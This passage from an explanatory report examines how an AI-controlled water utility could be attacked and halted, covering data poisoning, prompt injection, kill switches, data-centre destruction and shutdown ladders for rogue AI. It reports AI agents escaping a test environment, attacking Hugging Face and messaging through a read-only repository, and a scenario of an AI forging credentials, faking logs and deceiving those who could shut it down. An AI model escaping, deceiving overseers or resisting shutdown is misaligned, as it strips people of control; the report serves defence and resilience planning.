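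Attackers could also compromise the AI earlier, during training. They could alter the records it learns from, which is known as data poisoning, to teach it a wrong response that appears only in rare conditions, such as a large fire during a drought. They might not even need access to the records, because if the AI retrains regularly on live data, false sensor readings will end up in its training. The utility can keep dated, read-only copies of its records, test each new version of the AI on past emergencies, and run it beside the old one in shadow mode, without letting it control anything. These tests could still miss a trigger that nobody thought to try.

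Much of the software will come from suppliers. CISA advises operators to ask them for a list of software components and for details of how they embed AI and where they host the models. It also advises operators to seek contracts that let them disable AI features, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a July 2025 discussion among about fifty experts, who said that security at many leading AI developers was closer to that of a university or start-up than to that of an organisation guarding sensitive technology. They worried most about the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. If thieves took the weights of the utility's model, they could search for inputs that mislead it for as long as they liked, without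 connecting to the utility's network.

The utility's operational data also needs protection. CISA warns that gathering it in one place helps attackers plan more targeted physical damage, and a centralised AI controller depends on gathering it this way.

Large language models have a further weakness, because they receive both information and instructions as text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads, such as a maintenance report or an email. The agent that Perez describes had a related problem. It obeyed a stranger using its owner's display name because it could not tell whose instructions to follow. A model that takes in numbers and returns pump settings reads no text, so it does not have this weakness. CISA notes that language models usually work in the business part of an organisation, while other predictive models work closer to the equipment.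 The utility should maintain this separation, for example by letting a language model draft reports from exported data but not change pump settings.

### Passwords, network links and updates

The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 probably used stolen passwords. E-ISAC found that remote access to the control network apparently lacked two-factor authentication, and that weak monitoring could have let the attackers stay inside for six months or more. Ten years later, two-factor authentication was also missing at every affected Polish wind and solar farm. Many devices there still had their default passwords, and CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts across sites.

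Simple precautions protected some computers during the attack. At some Polish sites, the operator computers did not have the default password, and the attackers tried to break in but failed, leaving them unharmed.

CISA's alert on Ukraine recommends a second login factor of a different kind, because an intruder may be able to steal a password and a software certificate in the same way. It also advises that staff open remote access themselves, and only for a limited time. CISA's newer AI guidance adds that the AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators can then see which account changed a pump's settings, though they will still have to work out whether the AI was using its own account at the time.

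Attackers can get in even through a private network. The attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant through a wind farm that had no direct relationship with it. Both sites had devices on a private mobile data network that the grid operator used, and the network was configured to let any device contact any other. One controller at the plant was reachable over this network and still had its default password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and found that the configuration was common in Poland. It recommends isolating the devices from each other and, if an organisation cannot check a private network, trusting it no more than the internet.

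CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI has no permanent way in. That suits an advisory AI, but a centralised AI controller has to send settings back, so the utility can only narrow the return path, not close it. Sensor readings could leave through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets traffic pass in only one direction. Settings could return over a separate link that accepts only a station number, a target and a time. The station would then check the target against its own limits.

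An attacker can use updates to change many devices at once. At most of the affected Polish farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware, a device's built-in software, into the units that communicate with the grid operator, which made the units restart repeatedly. Some of the units could check an update's digital signature, which shows whether it comes from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned the check on. Turning it on might not have been enough, because CERT Polska notes that a software flaw allowed attackers to bypass it. Updating one region at a time would limit the damage from a malicious or faulty update.

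Attackers can also disable equipment without using updates. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its update process. They disabled the modems with ordinary management commands. The invented utility could reduce this danger by limiting how many stations one account can change in an hour. An emergency stop would need an exemption from this limit, which is another reason to protect the stopping mechanism carefully.

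### Field devices and the stopping mechanism

Attackers can disable local controllers and communication equipment at the far end of the loop without attacking the AI itself. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers corrupted the firmware of devices that connected substations to the network. At the smaller Polish plant, attackers changed passwords and set the addresses of ten network devices to unreachable values, probably with an automated script. Even an undamaged AI could not counter this, because its commands would no longer reach the equipment.

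Recovery then depends on people visiting sites with spare equipment and clean copies of each controller's program. Suppose attackers disable 40 pumping stations and a crew needs 90 minutes for each one, including travel, for a total of 60 hours of work. If the utility takes two hours to recognise the problem, it has ten hours left before the tanks run out and needs at least six crews. Pumps that staff can start by hand would give the crews more time.

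The stopping mechanism is also a target, because an attacker who reaches it can trigger it needlessly or prevent it from working when needed. In 2017, for example, attackers used the Triton malware to target the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), this system can halt the plant's process. The FBI dates the attacks to June and August of that year and reports that the US government blames a Russian state research institute.

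US prosecutors say the attackers caused two emergency shutdowns, according to SecurityWeek. The refinery closed for several days, according to CISA's advisory *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*. Attackers with that access might instead have left the plant running without protection, which would have been more dangerous. The dates of the shutdowns suggest that the plant restarted in the summer while the attackers still had a way in. Staff should treat an unexplained stop as a possible attack until they find the cause.

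The attackers in Ukraine in 2016 apparently had similar aims. They tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect electrical equipment before a fault can damage it, but Dragos reports that the attempt failed. SecurityWeek reported that Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later inferred that the attackers had wanted to cause a wider outage and physical destruction. The relay attack is a good reason to keep the invented utility's surge protection off any network that the AI uses.

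A kill switch for the AI can also be too easy or too hard to use. Perez compares the simplest kind of stop to the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can press it quickly in an emergency, but someone can also press it without cause and injure the riders. An attacker can cause a citywide emergency with one command if a single stolen password is enough to stop the utility's AI remotely. But if a stop needs approval from five managers, staff may not be able to halt a captured AI in time.

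The utility can ease this conflict with a good fallback, because an attacker who triggered the switch would then do far less damage, and the utility could make the switch easier to use. The rules for using the switch could also differ by area. A button inside a pumping station might free only that station from the AI's control and need no login, while a remote stop for the whole city would need stronger proof of who sent it.

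An attacker can trigger a dead man's switch without any password by interrupting its permission signal. Making the switch wait through short interruptions would prevent some false trips, but it would also give a captured AI more time to act. After repeated false trips, tired staff may disable the switch just before they need it. The utility should record each activation on a separate system and find out what caused it.

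The switch must also keep working when other systems fail. In 2015 the attackers in Ukraine reportedly scheduled the backup power supplies for the companies' servers to disconnect. A switch that relied on the same supplies could have failed with them.

### Which weaknesses are new with AI

Stolen passwords, open network links, corrupted firmware and exposed safety controllers can affect any industrial control system. These weaknesses were enough for the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, none of which depended on an AI controlling the equipment. An operator who concentrates on unusual attacks against the model could easily leave these more likely routes open.

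Using AI introduces the risks of adversarial inputs, data poisoning and prompt injection, which can also make recovery harder. Engineers can compare a local controller's program with a trusted copy to see what an intruder changed. The same comparison will show whether someone replaced the AI model after delivery, but not whether the model learned a fault from poisoned data. CISA warns that models whose decisions are difficult to explain can take longer to diagnose and repair.

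Attackers can use AI as well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' event in July 2025 thought that AI had so far changed attacks only gradually, and that attackers still relied mainly on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws, but that assessment is now out of date.

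The attackers at the smaller Polish plant had access for 11 days before they struck. A large group of AI agents might need much less time to explore a network, so a utility should not count on having days to notice an intruder. Most of the defences stay the same, but a person or software has to watch for intruders at night and over holidays.

### The attack surface of the water utility

Water systems already attract attackers. UNITED24 Media lists incidents at several small Polish wastewater plants in 2024 and 2025. It also reports a statement by Poland's deputy prime minister that authorities had stopped an intrusion into a major city's water supply "at the last minute". For the invented utility, the main points to protect are:

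| Point of attack | Possible consequence | Sign of trouble | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Deception: the AI lets a tank drain | Tank level does not match the flows | A second gauge with its own route to the control room |
| Training data and models | Deception: a wrong response in rare conditions | New and old versions disagree about past emergencies | Read-only records and trials in shadow mode |
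| Text that a language model reads | Takeover through a hidden instruction | The model requests something unrelated to its task | No permission to change pump settings |
| Operator passwords | Takeover of every pump | Logins at odd hours or from new places | Two-factor login and time-limited remote access |
| Network links | Silence, or a way in | Stations stop reporting, or unfamiliar devices connect | Stored schedules and isolated devices |
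| Software updates | Silence or takeover in many places at once | Versions change without notice, or devices keep restarting | Signature checks and updates by region |
| Local controllers | Pumps stop whatever the AI orders | A controller rejects the staff password | Offline backups and hand operation |
| Stopping mechanism | A false stop, or no stop in an emergency | A stop that nobody ordered, or a failed test | A separate network and a stop that leads to a safe state |

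The utility should probably start with passwords and remote access, which are cheap to improve and played a part in the attacks on both Ukraine and Poland. The independent tank gauges should come next, because without them staff have no good way to check whether the AI's picture of the city is accurate.

CISA's alert on Ukraine also advises operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The utility could practise for this by telling the night shift that any figure on the AI's screens may be false. The staff would then have to find out the real tank levels, take control of the pumps from the AI and keep water flowing, starting with whatever is in the tanks at that hour.

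## Judging what physical destruction would do

An attacker who cannot get into the hypothetical utility's network may still be able to destroy the building that houses its AI, and an accidental fire could do the same. At first, the pumping stations would follow their stored schedules, as they would after a cyberattack that disabled the AI. But to restore the AI, staff would need new machines, a place to run them and a copy of the software stored elsewhere.

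### What the AI physically depends on

The AI needs processors and storage, electricity, cooling, network links, staff and spare parts. Losing some of these stops it within seconds, while the loss of others goes unnoticed for months.

If cooling fails, staff may have only minutes before the AI's servers slow down and switch themselves off. Suppose the servers draw 100 kilowatts in a room containing 500 cubic metres of air. That air weighs about 600 kilograms, and warming one kilogram by 1°C takes about one kilojoule. The servers release 100 kilojoules of heat a second, so the air alone would warm by about 10°C a minute. Walls and metal absorb some of the heat, so the actual rise would be slower.

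A broken network link is harder to recognise from inside the data centre, because the AI keeps running and its machines look healthy. The fault is visible only at the pumping stations, which stop receiving commands.

| What the AI loses | What staff notice first | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Processors or storage | Commands stop, or arrive late if some machines survive | Hours with prepared spares, otherwise weeks or months |
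| Electricity | Batteries take over, then the servers stop | Hours for a damaged cable, months for large equipment |
| Cooling | The room heats up and servers switch off | Hours for a small part, days or weeks for a whole plant |
| Network links | Stations stop reporting while the AI runs normally | Hours for one cable, weeks if many sites need new equipment |
| Staff | Alarms go unanswered and repairs wait | Days to borrow people, a year or more to train them |
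| Spare parts | Nothing, until the next breakdown | As long as the supplier takes |

These times are rough planning assumptions, and a utility should replace them with its own suppliers' delivery times. It should also work out the order of repairs, because new servers can't run until the room has power and cooling. Late delivery of one large switch could therefore delay everything else.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

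AWS lost entire sites less than five months after its software failure of October 2025. On 1 March 2026, "objects" struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and fire, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. Firefighters cut power to the building and its backup generators. About a day and a half later, AWS confirmed that the objects were drones, The Stack reported.

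Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE directly, and another exploded near a third site, in Bahrain. Iran had launched them in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings, disrupted power and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep out intruders, but these do not stop drones.

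AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. These zones are separate sites within 100 kilometres of each other, with their own power, cooling and network connections. Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region and one in the Bahrain region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem reported disruption.

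*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the disruption as global as well as regional. Chan calls it localised, which fits the evidence better, since nearly all the affected companies that either source names operate in the Gulf. The software failure of October 2025 spread much further without damaging any buildings.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes an early update in which AWS promised to restore connectivity in "several hours". AWS later said it would need at least a day to repair the building, its power and its cooling, work with the local authorities and keep its staff safe. On 30 April the estimate was several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.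 By then, further strikes had put several zones out of action, and the Bahrain region was completely offline.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that AWS has not said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected.

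If a water utility has 12 hours of storage and its data centre is on fire, staff should start taking over the pumps immediately, even if the provider expects to restore service before the tanks run low. The utility can't wait to see whether that first estimate is right.

Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). For example, staff at the business news service EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS location and restored the missing data by hand from their office computers.

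Other customers had working machines available abroad but could not legally use them. Christian says that many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers have to keep their data in their own country. A utility may face similar rules for maps of its pipes and pumps, so before an emergency it should ask its regulator whether it may keep an encrypted copy abroad.

flyingpenguin's *AWS Knocked Offline by Trump War With Iran*, a commentator's blog post, says that in the undamaged UAE zone, too, the functions customers use to manage their machines returned errors, although machines already running continued to work. If that is right, a spare that is already running is more dependable than a plan to rent new machines after a disaster, which could fail just when many other customers are trying to do the same.

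Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The banks and Careem had no part in that work, but they used the same provider in the same region. A utility that rents computing takes on a similar risk from the provider's other customers. It could avoid that risk by running its computers in its own building, although an enemy might attack a water utility anyway.

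### Why separate sites can fail together

AWS designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone. The distance between zones protects them well against accidents, since a fire or flood at one site will rarely reach another. But an attacker can strike several sites on the same day.

Suppose a service needs any two of its three sites, and an event disables each site with probability h, independently of the others. The service then fails with probability:

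3h²(1 − h) + h³

If each site has a 1% chance of failing, a service that needs two of its three sites has about a 0.03% chance of failing, compared with 1% for a service at a single site. If attackers have a 70% chance of disabling each site, the three-site service has a 78% chance of failing, compared with 70% for a single site. The three-site service is more likely to fail than a single-site one whenever the chance of disabling each site is above 50%, because attackers need only two successes and have three chances to get them.

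A service that could run on any one of the three sites would have only a 34% chance of failing in the same attack. However, letting each site run alone could lead to conflicting commands. Suppose a copy of the AI runs at each site, and a broken cable cuts one copy off from the other two. If all three kept working, the isolated copy might signal a pump to speed up while the others signalled it to slow down.

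Designers often prevent copies of a system from giving conflicting orders by requiring a quorum, which means that the copies may act only while more than half of them can communicate and agree. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so they cannot give conflicting orders. A system with three sites can lose one and keep working, and a system with five can lose two.

When attackers destroy two of three sites, the third stops even if all its machines are intact, because it cannot distinguish destroyed sites from sites running normally behind a broken cable. Stopping is safer after a cable fault, but after a bombing it needlessly shuts down the last working controller.

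People can resolve this by finding out what happened. Staff at the invented utility could confirm that the other two sites had stopped, cancel those sites' permission to command the pumps, and then authorise the remaining site to run alone. They should not skip the first two steps to save time, because attackers might cut the cables to make staff start a second controller. If staff cannot confirm that the other sites have stopped, they should run the pumps by hand.

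Greater distance between sites also helps. AWS keeps its zones close together to reduce delays in copying data, but a water utility whose AI sends new settings every five minutes can tolerate longer delays. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, so the utility could put its second site in a distant part of the country, on a different power grid, without affecting the pumps.

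### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government lost much of its computing to an accidental fire. On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon, while workers were replacing backup batteries. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed all 384 batteries in the backup power system.

According to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*, the fire directly damaged 96 of the centre's 647 computer systems. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution. Officials later raised their count of affected systems to 709.

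Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that, three days after the fire began, the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 damaged systems. Technicians gave priority to the most important systems, but after three weeks only 31 of the 40 systems in the top class were working again, along with about 41% of those in the lowest class (Asia Business Daily, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*). The whole recovery took 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. That is 190 times as long as the invented utility's water would last.

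The government could not restore the G-Drive, an online store where officials kept their working documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* quotes a ministry source who said that the drive was too large to back up. Cost is a more convincing explanation, because a link carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy the whole drive in about eight days and would then have to carry only the changes.

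The same source said that the other 95 damaged systems had backups. These systems still took weeks or months to return. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that none of the 96 had standby servers ready to take over. Technicians therefore had to find machines, install the software, load the data and test the result before the systems could run again. They moved some systems to another government centre, in Daegu.

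A water utility needs to save less than a government does. It can measure its tank levels and pressures again, so it does not have to recover the latest readings. It does need:

- the AI model and the software that runs it
- the limits and stored schedules for each station
- a map of the pipes, pumps and valves
- the keys and passwords that let a new controller connect
- instructions that someone other than the original engineers can follow

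The utility should keep this material at another site, with at least one copy offline. Once a year, staff could load it onto spare machines and measure how long the AI takes to produce sensible settings in shadow mode. The backup batteries should have their own room, separated from the servers by a fire-resistant wall.

### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, want states to be able to disable each other's AI projects. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

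Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start with a state whose rival is close to building such a system. The rival might use it to dominate other countries, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger the first state, so it would rather sabotage the project than wait. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from racing ahead. All three believe that this situation already exists, and they want governments to make it more stable.

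The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants. Missile strikes would come later, although the three authors think these would probably be unnecessary. They recommend building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Under mutual assured destruction, nuclear states avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate, and an attack would be visible to everyone. To stop a rival from completing a dangerous AI system, a state would have to strike before the system was finished, so it would need to know how close the rival was. Jason Ross Arnold raised this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are training, and a more efficient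 method might need fewer computers than analysts expect. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information. Large projects involve many people and computers, which gives intelligence agencies many ways to learn about them. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose watching for the point at which AI carries out AI research without people. That gives analysts something more definite to look for, but AI could take over the research gradually, with no obvious moment to act.

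Escalation is a more serious problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), partly because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a much larger war. A government that fears such a war may not carry out its threat, and its rival may guess this. Supporters reply that covert sabotage and cyberattacks are less dangerous, and that governments can agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. But covert sabotage is a weak warning if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault, as staff at the Polish heat plant did. The strikes on AWS provide little evidence about the risk of escalation, because the war had already begun.

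Destroying one site may also achieve little if a project can move its work elsewhere. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, left missile strikes on computing and power infrastructure out of his detailed analysis because they would be difficult to carry out globally. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The same measures would help a state locate a rival's computing, but they would do little against a project that had already copied its weights to a secret location.

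Most of AWS's customers resumed work elsewhere, which supports this objection. Training a frontier model is harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs many specialised chips in one place or connected by fast links. An attack could therefore delay a project considerably without ending it. Whether a delay is enough depends on what governments do with the time.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience instead. The strategy aims to help the country withstand aggression from rivals that use advanced AI, however the technology develops. It does not aim to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

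A conflict over superintelligence could affect a water utility that has no part in building it, because the power plant that supplies a frontier data centre may also supply the city's pumps. When choosing a site for its controller, the utility should check which data centres share the site's power lines and network cables.

### When copies exist elsewhere

A fire that destroys an AI's only copy ends the AI, but if another copy is running elsewhere, the fire may not even interrupt it. Vermeer considers the extreme case of a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks for methods that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and examines three.

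The first method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire and could destroy small electronic parts. However, a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how well the method would work without trying it.

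Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Nuclear explosions meant to disable the AI with an electromagnetic pulse would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear states might see the explosions as the start of an attack and respond with their own weapons. The pulse could also wreck power grids, leaving people without electricity while the AI survived in shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that cutting power would be better wherever the authorities can identify specific targets.

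The second method is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. One approach is to make the largest network companies stop announcing routes, the information used to direct data across the internet. The United States would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

Another approach would be to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. That makes this option more practical, but stored copies of the addresses would keep many connections working for about a day. A capable AI could also save the numerical addresses and use them directly.

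Disconnecting cables would be more thorough but much harder. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass data to each other. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. The rest could still take other routes. None of these approaches would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to search for it without the internet. They would also lose many services that depend on the internet, possibly including the link between a water utility and its pumping stations.

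The third method is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into computers on a large scale. The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 showed that this ability is no longer speculative.

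Keeping control of a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one is harder. If its operators restrict it tightly, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but if they don't, it may become a second rogue AI. A built-in kill switch would let them shut it down afterwards, unless the rogue AI found the switch first. However, the specialised AI could legally use whole data centres, while its opponent would have to steal computing power. Vermeer considers this method more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative. He concludes that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and agree on joint plans in advance.

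The invented utility has an easier problem, because a copy of its AI cannot move water without credentials that the pumping stations accept. If staff cancel those credentials, the stations will reject commands from every copy that relies on them, whether it runs in the second data centre, on a supplier's servers or on a thief's computer. Cancelling them takes minutes and leaves the building and its records intact for investigators. Destroying the data centre would leave copies elsewhere with access to the stations.

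Cancelling credentials would not be enough if the AI had already created other accounts or altered the local controllers. The utility should keep an independent list of the accounts each station should accept, and regularly compare it with the accounts the station actually accepts. Staff also need a way to cancel access by hand at the station, in case the AI or an attacker has cut the network link.

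To shut down the AI, staff must also stop any running spare. An offline copy also survives a fire at the main site, but it cannot act until someone loads it onto a machine. The utility could keep several offline copies and only one running spare, with a written record of where each one is. Before restoring a copy after a suspected attack, staff should check that it dates from before the intrusion.

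## Choosing where to cut the system off, and in what order

Staff at the hypothetical utility could stop its AI from moving water by cancelling the credentials that the pumping stations accept. They could also shut down the model, switch off its servers or cut the electricity to the building. These options differ in how fast they work and what they leave running, and some could burst a water main or destroy the record of what went wrong.

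### Six places to interrupt the system

Perez identifies six sites where people can halt an AI system that acts through other software: the model, the interfaces through which the AI's program acts on other systems, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Different firms often control different sites. The invented utility runs everything in one building, so its staff can reach nearly all the sites. If it rented its model, it would need the supplier's help to stop the model or the servers that run it.

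The times below are planning assumptions, and the rest adapts Perez's analysis to a water utility.

| Site | Who usually controls it | How fast a cut works | What may keep running | What else the cut disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Seconds, once the provider acts | Commands already sent | Other services that use the model |
| Interfaces to pumps and valves | The utility | Seconds | The AI, which may try another route | Coordination between stations |
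| Program's server | The utility or a cloud operator | Seconds to minutes | The model, or a spare copy of the program | Other software on that server |
| Model's servers | Model provider | Minutes | The program and commands already sent | Other customers of those servers |
| Processors | Data-centre operator, chip maker or regulator | Minutes, if the operator can disconnect them | Copies on other processors | Other work on the same processors |
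| Power supply | Data centre or electricity company | At once without backup power, otherwise up to days | Anything with batteries or generators | Everything in the building, including logs |

Stopping the model does not cancel commands it has already produced. Suppose the AI sends each of 40 pumping stations its settings an hour ahead, one for every five minutes. When the model stops, up to 480 settings could be waiting at the stations, and the pumps would still carry them out.

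If staff cut one interface, the AI may retry, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. An AI that lost its link to the pumps but could still write maintenance orders might ask a crew to change the pump settings by hand. Cancelling the AI's credentials at the stations closes all its network routes to the pumps at once. Crews also need to know that orders from the AI are no longer valid.

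Shutting down the program's server may achieve little if other software automatically restarts the program elsewhere, as the utility's engineers would normally want after a breakdown. Shutting down the model's servers leaves the program running. If engineers wrote the program to repeat the last setting whenever the model returns no output, the pumps will stay at that setting while demand changes.

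Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities must locate AI chips before they can shut them down. They considered data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, technically ready, but gave their lowest rating to controls built into the chips themselves, including designs that stop a chip unless someone renews its permission.

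Cutting the power stops the machines in the building, but it can corrupt the logs that investigators need. It also can't reverse anything the AI has already done, so a valve the AI closed a minute earlier stays closed.

After OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Perez added the channels between agents to the places where a system should be cut off. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared software repository they were only supposed to read. A utility that uses several AI agents should therefore be able to cut the channels between them as well as their access to equipment.

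The utility has to work out the shutdown order itself, because Perez's numbering is not a shutdown sequence and none of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined provides for a halt at several sites at once.

### Narrow and broad cuts

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also sorts kill switches by where they act, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. In this scheme, each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch but may not own or have developed the AI. Its main addition to Perez's similar scheme is that every level offers both narrow and broad cuts. A network operator can block a single address or sever the links between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

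The breadth of the cut should depend on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only have to block an address or restrict access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several organisations may have to make broader cuts together.

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials may need to know several things before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which cut would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that cut and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The utility can settle most of this in advance. It can list the owner of each switch, with a phone number that someone answers at night, and test the list twice a year.

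The least disruptive cut is harder to find while staff are still unsure what is wrong. If they remove one station from the AI's control and the fault turns out to affect all 40, they have lost time. If the stations have stored schedules, staff should probably withdraw the AI's permission everywhere first and return healthy regions to it later. Without stored schedules, a broad cut would be much more dangerous, so they would have to try narrow ones first.

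### Why cutting grid power comes last

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), sets out a ladder of six responses to an AI that has escaped its operator's control. Disconnection from the electricity grid is at the top, as the least precise and most costly response.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
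| 2. Disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | They miss one path, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
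| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. Under the licence, the developer has no operational control over the adapted model. The AI also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong, and by then the first three steps have failed.

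A capable AI might also cause several of these failures deliberately, by deceiving or pressuring the people who could order a shutdown, or by compromising the software that would carry it out. Treating the steps as independent safeguards is therefore risky, because an AI that defeats one step may use the same access to defeat the next.

The main practical weakness of cutting grid power is that data centres can keep running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which this happened. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In February 2025, about 40 of them switched to backup power when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. That summer, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres it served used backup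 power for several days, according to the state's environment department, which Gottlieb cites in *Data Centers and Outages*.

Governments rely on data centres' ability to run on backup generators. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). If officials disconnected such a site from the grid to stop an AI, they might wait days for its fuel to run out, and operators could order more.

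Some companies plan data centres that run without the grid, so cutting grid power would not shut them down. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) suggests that further problems with these projects could leave AI more dependent on the grid than many companies hope.

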